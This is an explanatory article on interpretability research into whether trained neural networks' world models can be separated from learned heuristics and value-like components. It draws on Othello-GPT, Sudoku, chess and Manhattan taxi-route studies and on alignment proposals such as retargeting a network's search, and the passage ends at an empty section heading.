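# Separating world models from heuristics and values inside trained neural networks

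## What would have to be separated, and how one could tell

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Training changes the weights in small steps until the program's outputs suit some objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, winning at a board game or steering a machine. Engineers choose the objective and the layout of the network, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network follows, and they can learn very little about it by looking at the weights. Interpretability researchers try to work out the procedure by examining the network's internals, mostly its *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes from a given input and passes on.

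Much of this research concerns *world models*, which are internal structures that represent the state of an environment, how that state changes, or both. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) connects the concept with the psychologist Kenneth Craik's idea that the human mind builds "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events, and with the neurons in rats' brains that track the animal's location. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, some designers build in a world model as a separate part, so researchers already know where it is. Researchers have also reported map-like structure in some systems that have no such part.

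A network that has learned a world model has usually also learned shortcuts that bypass the model and something that steers the system toward some outcomes over others. It is an open question whether anyone can tell these apart inside the network and extract the world model without the rest. Several proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on the answer.

### A robot with a map, a habit and a ranking

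Suppose a single trained network controls a robot that carries parcels around a hospital. The robot delivers well, and its engineers want to know how.

If the robot has a map, part of it would be a *state representation*, which encodes the current situation (the robot is in the west corridor, the lift is shut, the parcel on board is for the pharmacy). Another part would be a *transition model*, which encodes what follows from a given state and action (driving through the next door leads into radiology, pressing the button opens the lift). A network can have a state representation without a transition model. For example, it could track the robot's position perfectly and store a turn for each position, without predicting where the turn leads. People who say that a network "has a world model" often have evidence only for the state representation.

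The robot may also have habits, such as turning left at red doors. In the hospital where it trained, the lifts happened to be to the left of red doors, so turning left worked and training reinforced it. This habit is a *heuristic*, a local rule that maps a pattern directly to an action, or to an update of an internal quantity, without predicting consequences.

Something must also determine where the robot goes. If it carries two parcels and always delivers the pharmacy's first, it may contain a *value-like component*, which ranks states, plans or outcomes, or steers behaviour towards some of them. A *goal representation* is narrower and consists of activations that encode the current target, such as the pharmacy's location. In reinforcement learning, a *value function* is the expected future reward from a state. This forecast need not be a preference, since a network could accurately predict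 the robot's score without its actions ever depending on that prediction. The *policy* is the whole mapping from situations (and goals, where the robot receives them) to actions.

Philosophers distinguish representations that should match the world from those that the world should come to match. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that this distinction may apply even to internal states much simpler than beliefs and desires, though his own account covers only the first kind. For a robot heading to a pharmacy, a map that shows the pharmacy's old location is wrong, whereas a goal of being at the pharmacy is merely unmet until the robot arrives. Both the pharmacy's position and the robot's target could be stored as a pair of coordinates. Whether a pair represents a position or a target depends on how the rest of the network uses it.

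Behaviour alone will not show whether a system is using a world model or heuristics. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, whose partner phones to ask her to fetch the children from a school she has never driven to from where she is. She gets there, perhaps because she has a map in her head, but she may also have tried every route in turn or followed a rule, such as "take every right turn", that happens to work in her town. Failure would not have shown that she had no map either, because the map could be slightly wrong or the roads closed. The engineers have the same problem with the robot. They can expose a habit of turning left at red doors by putting a red door where a left turn leads nowhere, but a robot with many habits could still succeed in a great many situations, so at some point they have to look inside it.

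### When a layer contains a model of the world

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wanted a definition that experimenters could check against activations. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner, so the definition applies to the delivery robot with little change.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the real hospital, with the robot in it |
| X | the input | camera images |
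| Z | activations at some middle layer | a long list of numbers |
| Y | the output | motor commands |
| M | the world model | a floor plan with a dot for the robot |

The camera supplies an observation function α from W to X. The network's earlier layers compute a function f₁ from X to Z, and its later layers a function f₂ from Z to Y. Two more functions lead to the floor plan: a modelling function φ₁, which simplifies the real hospital as a surveyor would, and a readout g, which extracts a floor plan from the activations. The layer contains a world model when

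φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

Two routes lead from the hospital to the floor plan. One goes through the surveyor, and the other goes through the camera, the early layers and the readout. If both routes always produce the same floor plan, the diagram of arrows "commutes", and the layer holds the model.

A network can contain a model without using it. To count the model as used, Li and colleagues require a further function φ₂ that computes the output from the model alone, so that φ₂ ∘ g = f₂. The network's function then factors through the floor plan, and nothing else in the layer affects the motors. They call such a model causally complete and expect to find one only in small synthetic tasks. The weaker and more realistic condition is that the model predicts some aspect of the output, such as whether the robot turns left or right. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017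 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, the network wrote positive text. The neuron controlled the tone of the text without determining the next character.

The definition is too easy to satisfy, because one could pick an arbitrary readout g and call its output the "model". So φ₁ and g must both belong to classes of simple functions fixed in advance; g is usually linear. Even then, the model may come from the data rather than from the network's work. If the robot's input included a signal from a positioning beacon, the robot's coordinates would appear in the activations without the network having to compute them. Li and colleagues therefore call a model *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it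 directly from the input. Counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear model of gender and of countries and their capitals, so finding geography in a language model does not by itself show that the network learned it. One check is to replace the trained layers with a random function and see whether a readout does as well from its output.

A model is *emergent*, in their terms, if no equally simple function could read it off the output either. If the engineers had trained the robot to report its position, for example, we would expect to find that position in a middle layer.

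The definition leaves three gaps that matter for separation. First, it covers only state representations, and Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to later work. Second, it tolerates mixtures, because real networks satisfy the equation only approximately, and the remainder may well be what they call "miscellaneous heuristics". They think many networks combine world models with heuristics, and they speculate that in general-purpose systems a world model will hold only for some range of situations. Third, the equation does not require M to be free of values, a gap they do not discuss. M could be the distance to the robot's current destination, or the reward it can expect by evening. Both are fairly simple functions of the hospital and the delivery list, so either could pass. The diagram can establish that a layer tracks something, but other evidence is needed to show whether the network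 uses it to describe situations or to rank them.

### Probes, edits and ablations

A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to read some quantity off a network's activations. The robot's engineers would run it for a day and record one layer's activations along with the robot's true position. They would then fit the probe on part of the recording and score it on the rest. A high score shows that the layer carries information about position in a form simple enough for the probe to extract. A smaller probe gives stronger evidence that the later layers could extract it too, because a large one might work out the position itself.

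A successful probe shows only that later layers could use the information it finds. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical layer in two halves, one containing a perfect world model and the other containing everything that the later layers read. A probe would find the world model even though it had no effect on the network's output. This is plausible because camera images contain plenty of information that is irrelevant to deliveries, such as the time of day in the colour of the light, and training puts no particular pressure on the network to discard it. A linear probe on a layer with thousands of dimensions also has so much freedom that it will probably find some simple fact about the world. Probes can also detect something that merely correlates with their target. If the pharmacy has the only green floor in the building, a probe for "near the pharmacy" may be detecting green floors.

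In a *causal intervention*, researchers edit or remove activations or weights and check whether behaviour changes as their interpretation predicts. Suppose the engineers overwrite "west corridor" with "east corridor" in the layer where their probe found it. If they have found the state representation, the robot should make the turns that would be correct from the east corridor. If it stops or drives into a wall, they have learned only that the edit damaged something.

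Interventions can in principle tell the components apart, because changing each kind should affect the robot's behavior differently. If the engineers overwrite its position, the robot still heads for the same destination but makes the turns that would be right from the false position. If they overwrite the target, it navigates correctly from its actual position to a different destination. If they invert the ranking, it visits the same rooms in a different order. If turning left at red doors is really a habit, a false "red door" signal should make the robot turn left regardless of its position or destination.

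*Ablation*, the crudest intervention, involves deleting a component or replacing it with its average value to see what stops working. It needs a control, such as removing a random direction of the same size, to show how much harm comes from damage in general. Measuring other abilities shows whether the harm is specific. In Yetman's example, if deleting what looked like part-of-speech information leaves a language model's grammar intact but makes it confuse dogs with horses, the label was wrong. Yetman also adopts a condition from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that editing one piece of information should leave the outputs of probes for other pieces unchanged. This is about the most direct test of whether components can be separated. For the robot, it means deleting the ranking, then checking whether the position probe is as accurate as before and whether the robot can still find its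 way around the building.

A null result is harder to interpret because networks often hold the same information twice, and removing one copy then changes nothing even though both were in use. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers share. Several layers may therefore add the same world model to it, and Li and colleagues warn that an effective edit may have to change that model at several layers.

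In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about a feature on six levels. The first requires only that some decoder do better than a guess that ignores the activations. The second requires that a stated kind of decoder read the feature accurately, the third that the feature's own direction be recovered, and the fourth that behaviour stay intact when a reconstruction replaces the activations. The fifth requires an intervention that changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth requires that the account predict the results of experiments not used to build it. They do not assume that a claim that meets one level also meets the level below. Most probing results belong on the lower levels. A claim that a map can be separated from a ranking needs evidence from the upper levels for both components.

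### Features that share dimensions

Single neurons seldom correspond to single concepts. In a *distributed representation*, each feature is spread over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to several features. The features can still be separable. For example, if one neuron encodes position and another encodes urgency, rotating the two feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions remain perpendicular, so reversing the rotation recovers each feature exactly.

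*Superposition* is the harder case. Here a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular and they interfere. Shi and colleagues work through three features in two dimensions. Suppose the robot's network has two neurons to hold "red door ahead" (the trigger of a habit), "in the west corridor" (a piece of map) and "urgent parcel" (an input to the ranking). Spread as far apart as possible, the three directions sit at 120 degrees to each other:

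red door = (1, 0), west corridor = (−1/2, √3/2), urgent parcel = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Any two of them have a cosine of −0.5. To read a feature, take the dot product of the activations with its direction.

| What is active | Red door reads | West corridor reads | Urgent parcel reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| red door | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| red door and west corridor | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
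| west corridor, after removing the red-door direction | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

A red door alone shifts the reading for the parcel by half a unit, though nothing about the parcel has changed. The network can correct for this with a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. With one feature active, the ReLU removes the interference and recovers the feature exactly. With two active, each reads at half strength. With all three active, the directions cancel, and no decoder could distinguish that situation from one with no features active. The last row shows the problem for anyone hoping to separate components. When the engineers remove the habit's trigger, the map loses a quarter of its signal even though no red door is present.

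No other arrangement would have a smaller total squared overlap than the triangle. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on this total for *d* unit-length directions in *m* dimensions, d(d − m)/m, which is 1.5 here. The triangle has six ordered pairs at 0.25 each, so its total equals the bound.

Networks do find such arrangements in training. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes small networks trained to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually active kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere with each other. Triangles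 also appeared in the experiments. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, so the numbers in the table only illustrate how an edit can leak.

Superposition also makes a low score from a linear probe poor evidence that a feature is missing. Shi and colleagues show that when two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, a linear probe can never account for more than half the variation in either, however rare the features are. They also show that a decoder with a ReLU comes close to perfect as the features become rarer.

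### Why anyone wants the parts separately

Interest in this separation comes largely from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes to "retarget the search" by finding the network's internal concept of the desired goal and its internal process for searching for plans, then rewiring that process to aim at that concept. The proposal assumes that the network contains a search process that accepts different targets, and that its concepts resemble ours. Wentworth acknowledges that it leaves open which target to choose, and says he would not trust it with a superintelligence.

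Commenters on the post doubted that search can be separated from goals so cleanly. One pointed to A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which paths to explore. (Computer scientists also call this estimate a heuristic, but it is different from the robot's left turn.) If the estimate is specific to the old goal, changing the goal means replacing the estimate too. Another commenter observed that most of what makes the chess program Stockfish fast would be useless if the aim were to have as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that good estimates often depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide to any exit. Both kinds of estimate plainly exist. The robot could use straight-line distance for every room in the hospital,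 or it could have learned a table of travel times to the pharmacy. It is an empirical question which kind training tends to produce.

A few months later Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, put the weight on the map. He argued that a full understanding of an advanced AI's world model would be enough for alignment, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. With the concepts in hand, developers could retrain the AI to aim at the right one, or retarget its search. They could also throw away everything except the world model and train a new policy on top of it, which has the attraction that no values left over from the first training could lead the new policy astray. Or they could write a planner by hand to run on the extracted model. (In 2025 he went on to an agenda for producing such a world model on its own.)

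Ruthenis expects this to be feasible because a world model has to serve many other parts of the system, including the planner, the habits, and the components that carry values. All of them must be able to look up any concept in it, so the concepts should share a consistent and stable format, and whoever works out that format can read the whole model at once. A heuristic or a value needs orderly inputs and outputs, but other parts don't have to look things up inside it. Its internals can therefore be disorganized in any way, and researchers would have to decipher each one separately. He also relies on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the conjecture that the world itself determines which ways of dividing it into concepts are efficient, so that different minds converge on them.

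The argument is plausible, but no experiment supports it, and Ruthenis himself supplies some of the contrary evidence. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model gave the new location when asked about the tower, but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. If the model had a single shared store of facts, the edit would have affected both answers. Ruthenis suspects that unified world models partly exist undetected in present systems and partly arise only at higher levels of capability. He is less confident about the "simulation engine" that runs scenarios forward than about the store of concepts, and he expects habits and values to interfere heavily with the simulations. In the robot's terms, the transition model should be harder to extract cleanly than the stock of concepts.

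The first commenter under the post made the most telling objection. The same physical world can be divided up in many ways, and a network's training determines which of them it represents strongly, weakly or hardly at all. So one cannot count on finding the right concepts in an arbitrary finished AI. Ruthenis's own example partly supports this, since a self-driving car has no use for aircraft overhead and training would discard any representation of them. He agreed that an AI would learn only the levels of description it had a use for, but replied that concepts such as "do what I mean" should be concrete enough to appear anyway, unless the natural abstraction hypothesis is false.

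The reply shows that "separate" has two meanings. A world model can be separate from an objective because the network represents the two in different activations, or because the objective did not influence what the model contains. The hospital robot's map might be extracted with no trace of the ranking in the same activations and still have no fire exits on it, because no parcel ever went to one. A new policy for leading patients out of a burning building would use that map and lack them too.

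Ruthenis's view predicts that a single decoding method should recover the robot's whole floor plan, including rooms that were not used to fit the method. Steering, ranking and planning should all use that floor plan, so moving the pharmacy in it should change every behaviour that depends on where the pharmacy is. The left turn at red doors and the ranking of destinations should have to be worked out piece by piece. Evidence against him would include several partial maps in different formats, one for each task, edits that change only some of the behaviours that depend on the map, or a floor plan that nobody can alter without disturbing the ranking. Because he expects unified models mainly in very capable systems, a tangled map in a small network would be weaker evidence against him than a tidy one would be for him. He would also be wrong if the ranking turned out to be as easy to read as the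 map.

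## Othello: a board representation computed by many local rules

Much of the evidence that a network can learn a world model that wasn't built in comes from a small network trained on Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. The discs are black on one side and white on the other, and four of them occupy the centre squares at the start. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, along a row, column or diagonal, between itself and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Letters name the rows and numbers the columns, so C4 is directly below B4.

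In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in records of Othello games. Each record listed the squares in order of play. The network never received the rules, the colours or a picture of the board. A simulator produced the 20 million training games by picking legal moves at random, so the best possible prediction is to spread the probability evenly over the legal moves. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorisation cannot explain this, because when the researchers withheld every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

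### Reading the board and changing it

To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the untrained network. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she was not impressed at first, because such a probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and then compute the board itself.

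The researchers also edited the network's representation of the board. They took a partial game, chose one disc, and changed the activations in several successive layers until the probe classified that disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every legal move it missed and every illegal one it included. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. On a further thousand boards that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

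Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes squares as "mine" or "yours", from the standpoint of whoever moves next, rather than as black or white. This suits a network that predicts both players' moves, since the rules are the same for both. But the direction that represents "black" on one turn represents "white" on the next, so a linear probe for black has no fixed direction to find. With the squares relabelled as "mine" or "yours", linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate. Editing also became simpler. Adding a single vector at each layer flipped a disc and left 0.10 errors per position, about as good as the older method, and erasing a disc left 0.02. Mitchell says this result changed her mind about the board, especially after she and some collaborators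 tried and failed to disprove it.

Representing whose disc is on a square took more learning than representing whether the square is empty. Whether a square is empty follows directly from whether its name has come up in the record, and Nanda and colleagues could read it with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier moves to the current one. So "empty" hardly counts as learned in the strict sense. Disc ownership does count, because one move can flip discs several squares away, and later moves can flip them back.

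However, a probe may be able to read a board that the network does not use. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions of the network. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read most of its board. But editing that board did not change its predictions in the expected way, so it must have relied on something else. The edits worked in a four-layer network. In the full eight-layer network, they had no effect in the last two layers, although the probes were close to their most accurate there. The network had apparently already used the board in earlier layers.

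From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct list of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. This happened more often as the board filled up. They suspect that simpler rules are enough at that stage, when fewer squares are empty and more of those are legal moves. Yet editing the network's internal board in late positions still changed its predictions, leaving 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. Most likely, shortcuts and the internal board both contribute to the prediction. If so, a successful edit does not prove that the network depends on the board alone.

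### One neuron, three positions

None of this explains how the network computes the board. A person would replay the game, flipping discs after each move, but Othello-GPT has too few layers to do that. Each update depends on the one before, so, as Nanda and colleagues point out, replaying the game would take as many layers as there are moves. The network has eight layers, and a game can have up to sixty moves.

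In 2024, student researchers Lin and colleagues studied individual neurons and concluded that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics". By Mitchell's account, they found many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board, and conjectured that the network adds up the rules' outputs instead of running one compact algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example, neuron 421 in layer 1 (L1N421). Its rule is that if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 all shift towards "theirs".

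The four squares run down one column from the top edge. "They" means the player who has just moved, and "I" means the player whose move the network must predict. The rule can leave out D4 because it is a centre square and has held a disc since the start. Here is what the neuron would do in three invented positions.

| B4, C4, D4 before the move | Flipped in this column | B4, C4, D4 after the move | Where the rule is right |
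|---|---|---|---|
| mine, mine, theirs | B4 and C4 | theirs, theirs, theirs | all three squares |
| mine, theirs, mine | B4 | theirs, theirs, mine | B4 and C4 |
| theirs, mine, mine | nothing | theirs, mine, mine | B4 only |

In the first position, the new disc at A4 and the old one at D4 trap my two discs, and the neuron's update is fully correct. In the second, the old trapping disc is at C4, so D4 stays mine, but the neuron still pushes D4 towards "theirs". In the third, nothing changes in the column (the move at A4 must trap discs in another direction to be legal), and the neuron is wrong about two of the three squares. The neuron activates in all three positions because its activation depends only on whether B4 and C4 hold discs, not whose they are.

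When one rule is wrong, other rules must outweigh it. Mitchell notes that the rules sometimes contradict each other but together nearly always produce the right board. A rule about column 4 also doesn't apply to column 5, so the same situation there needs separate rules.

### How much of the network follows such rules

Singh and colleagues searched for rule-following neurons automatically. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions used to predict how active the neuron will be. The questions could cover whether a square was mine, theirs or empty, which move came last and which discs it flipped, with at most four questions on any path. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%). Many of the rules are conditions for a legal move. For instance, I may play C1 if it is empty, D2 is theirs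 and E3 is mine. This rule is local, but unlike the rule in L1N421 it is never wrong, because it is part of the rules of Othello.

To test whether the trees described what the neurons did, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they removed the same neurons, or held them at their average activity, its performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. So the trees preserve much of what those neurons contribute.

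A finer test gave weaker results. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers removed the neurons that supposedly detect one way of making a move there legal, such as along a particular diagonal. They then compared target positions, where that line made the move legal, with control positions, where only a different line did. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 in the target positions and 0.031 in the controls. It fell below a tenth of its original value in 29% of the target positions and 9% of the controls. Removing the neurons had a larger effect in the target positions, as expected, but in most of them the move kept a substantial part of its probability. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms they have not found.

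More than half of the neurons in layer 5 also have no good tree. Some may follow rules that need more than four questions, and others may work only in groups, which a method that examines neurons one at a time cannot detect. The trees fit the earlier layers, which build the board representation, less well than layers 5 and 6. The paper also cites work by Maar on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not follow rules of this kind. "Bag of heuristics" is therefore a fair description of a good part of the network, but applying it to the rest is conjecture.

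### Whether the findings conflict

The probe and neuron findings are compatible, because the probes show what a layer encodes and the neurons show how the model computes it. The hospital robot could keep an accurate floor plan up to date with hundreds of separate rules, such as "if the light over the west lift is red, mark that lift as shut", and it would still have a floor plan. Similarly, Othello-GPT's state representation covers the whole board in one format, and many small rules write to it and read from it.

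Mitchell wants a world model to be abstract and easy to use as well as causally effective. She compares Othello-GPT to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that predicted the planets' positions, rather than to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. She argues that if the conjecture about heuristics is right, the network could not adapt to a ten-by-ten board. That is surely true, but a network that had learned the rules in full generality could not adapt either, because Othello-GPT's vocabulary has one word for each of the sixty playable squares and no way to name a new one.

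The impossible boards are a fairer test of generality. The network predicted their legal moves almost perfectly despite never having encountered them, so the rules it uses to compute legal moves from the board do not depend on familiar positions. Nobody can run the same test on the rules that compute the board from the moves played, because no record of play ends in an impossible position. The closest available test is the games that opened with C5. The network handled those well too, although other openings can lead to some of the same boards.

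For anyone who hopes to extract a world model, the board is easier to recover than the rules. A linear readout recovers the board, and there seems to be only one copy of it at the depth where Singh and colleagues looked. After they deleted the directions their probes used in layer 5, newly trained linear probes did no better than chance, though a copy that needs a nonlinear decoder could have survived. Nanda and colleagues found directions that encode which discs the last move flipped, and editing them changes the predictions, but these directions only record what has just happened. No experiment here tested for a transition model that can compute the board that would follow from a move that has not yet been played. A researcher who copied out the network's rules would end up with a long list of special cases, many of them only usually right, and would do better to use the published rules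 of Othello.

Language models with different architectures seem to learn a representation of the Othello board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven such models on Othello, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and arrived at very similar features.

### Sudoku: a different map and a separate trigger

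A completed Sudoku is a 9×9 grid in which every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions produced by a solving program. The transformer solved 97.5% of unseen puzzles.

The researchers first tried the kind of probe that had worked for Othello, which reads the contents of each cell, but its accuracy never exceeded 80%. Probing for whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box worked perfectly in the middle layers. The network organises its information by these units, which are the ones the rules mention. A 7 may go in a cell if there is no 7 in its row, column or box, and the position of an existing 7 within the row makes no difference. If the researchers had stopped at the first probe, they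 would have reported a rather poor world model.

They then edited the activations so that the network represented the digit it was about to place as already present in that cell's row, column and box. The network's first choice changed in 99% of cases. When they made the edit in the middle layers, the new choice was a valid move on the real grid about three times in four, so the edit had mostly redirected the network rather than just breaking it. Some attention heads checked particular regions of the grid. Removing one of these heads raised the scores of illegal moves in its region and slightly lowered them in a comparable region.

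A separate mechanism picks the move. In the last layer, 91 neurons each respond to one cell and activate when only a single digit is still possible there. By that point the correct digit almost always outranks the other eight for that cell. The neuron raises the scores of all nine digits by nearly the same amount, which in effect selects that cell to be filled next. On grids with two such cells, the network normally splits its probability between them. Removing the neurons for one cell took away 0.59 of the correct digit's probability there and left the other cell's move intact.

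These neurons are a heuristic for choosing what to do next, and they reproduce the order used by the solving program, which always filled in forced cells before trying anything else. Because they sit in the last layer, removing them cannot disturb the map of rows, columns and boxes in the layers before. Removing the map, however, would leave the neurons with nothing to respond to. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied one architecture, one type of puzzle and one method of editing the map, so it is too early to say how common this arrangement is.

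### Predicting players who want to win

Othello-GPT was not trained to prefer one legal move to another, because its training games contained no strategy. The Sudoku network copies a program that solves puzzles in a fixed manner. Both networks are useful for studying a world model alongside heuristics, but neither was trained to favor some outcomes over others, so they cannot show what happens to a world model when the same network also ranks the states it represents.

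Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 110,000 championship games, in which people were trying to win. Its predictions depended on many squares besides those that make a move legal, as expected for strategic play. Nonlinear probes recovered the board less accurately from this network than from the first, with an error rate of 9.4% at best. But the second network may just have learned the game less thoroughly, since it had seen less than 1% as many games and its top prediction was illegal 5% of the time. The higher error rate therefore doesn't establish that learning to play well distorted its board representation.

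Adam Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a transformer that learned to predict the next character in records of real chess games. It encodes an estimate of the players' strength as well as the board. A linear probe can tell players rated below 1550 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, from those above 2050, and does so significantly better than a probe on an untrained network. The estimate helps prediction because weak and strong players choose different moves in the same position, and in the final layers it influences which move the network selects.

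That estimate represents how good the person who made these moves is at chess. An experimenter who edited it and saw the play improve might mistake it for the network's own desire to win.

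## Taxi routes in Manhattan: a faithful map and a separate signal for the destination

Unlike the Othello and Sudoku networks, a transformer trained on taxi rides receives a destination at the start of every ride, so researchers can check whether its map and its destination are in different activations. They have disagreed about whether it has a usable map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the routes such networks produce and judged the map behind them incoherent. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of one of the same networks and found an accurate map.

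### Judging a map by its routes

The map of Manhattan in these experiments has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets connecting them. Each training sequence gives an origin and a destination, then the moves between them as compass directions such as N or SW, then a stop signal. The network never receives coordinates or a picture of the map. Vafa and colleagues made three training sets. Two used the endpoints of real taxi rides, one joining them by the shortest route and the other by the shortest route under simulated traffic. The third used random walks, with the "destination" set to wherever the walk ended.

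They trained a transformer on each set to predict the next move, and all three did well on the usual tests. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid for endpoint pairs absent from training, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest. A linear probe also identified the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues thought these tests were too lenient. They describe a variant of Connect Four with seven columns and a thousand rows, where a player can legally move in any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random keeps no record of the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. Two positions may differ only in which moves they allow many turns later, so a good test has to check more than the next move.

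Their *compression test* takes two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination still ahead, so the same continuations are possible after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after the first route and check that it gives every move in them a probability above 1% when they follow the second route. A single exception counts as a failure. The random-walk network passed in half the cases, and the other two networks passed in 10% or fewer. A companion test checks whether the network allows different continuations when the situations differ, and the random-walk network was almost perfect on it.

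In the *detour test*, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen move with another legal one. In a harsher version, they used the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability. When they did this for a tenth of the moves, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 6%. The random-walk network was barely affected at that rate, but only 51% of its routes were valid when three-quarters of the moves were replaced.

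Finally, the researchers drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their algorithm fixed the intersections at their true locations and used real streets wherever it could. When the network made an impossible move, the algorithm added a street that made as much of the remaining route valid as possible. The random-walk network's map was full of streets that crossed over others or ran east while labelled northwest. Random errors would not explain this, because when the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

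The same tests also distinguish the two Othello networks from the previous section. On the compression test, the network trained on random games scored 0.98 and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Again, this may just be because the championship network was trained on far fewer games.

### What a network learns next

A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested for world models by training networks on new tasks. If a network represents Othello boards, how it generalises from a few examples should depend on the board. The researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this with 100 different labellings. They call the method an *inductive bias probe*. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others. A network that represents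 the board should predict the same label for two games that reach the same board, and often different labels for games that reach different boards.

On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello had improved neither score. But when both learned to say which colour had more discs, the Othello-trained network reached 96% accuracy and the other 75%, so the first must already have held useful information about the board. A layer can hold both the board and a good deal of information about the order of the moves, and further training may use either. The probe measures which one further training tends to use, so a low score doesn't rule out a representation of the board that a linear readout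 would find.

The best-known result from this work concerns planets. A transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted orbits almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. They searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not even depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

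This is strong evidence that the network did not organise what it had learned around forces. Vafa and colleagues take it as evidence of piecemeal heuristics, but Kepler predicted orbits from the geometry of ellipses, without forces, and that was also a model of the solar system. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that whether a transformer learns a Keplerian or a Newtonian model depends on how much of the orbit it receives as input. Its activations fitted the Newtonian description with a context length of 2 and the Keplerian one with a context length of 100.

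The 2025 experiments also suggest that the Othello networks relied on the set of legal next moves instead of the full board. When the researchers trained a network to output the board, its prediction often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. All five architectures tested were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Training had apparently rewarded the networks for tracking the legal next moves, and the rest of the board mattered less.

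### The map inside the network

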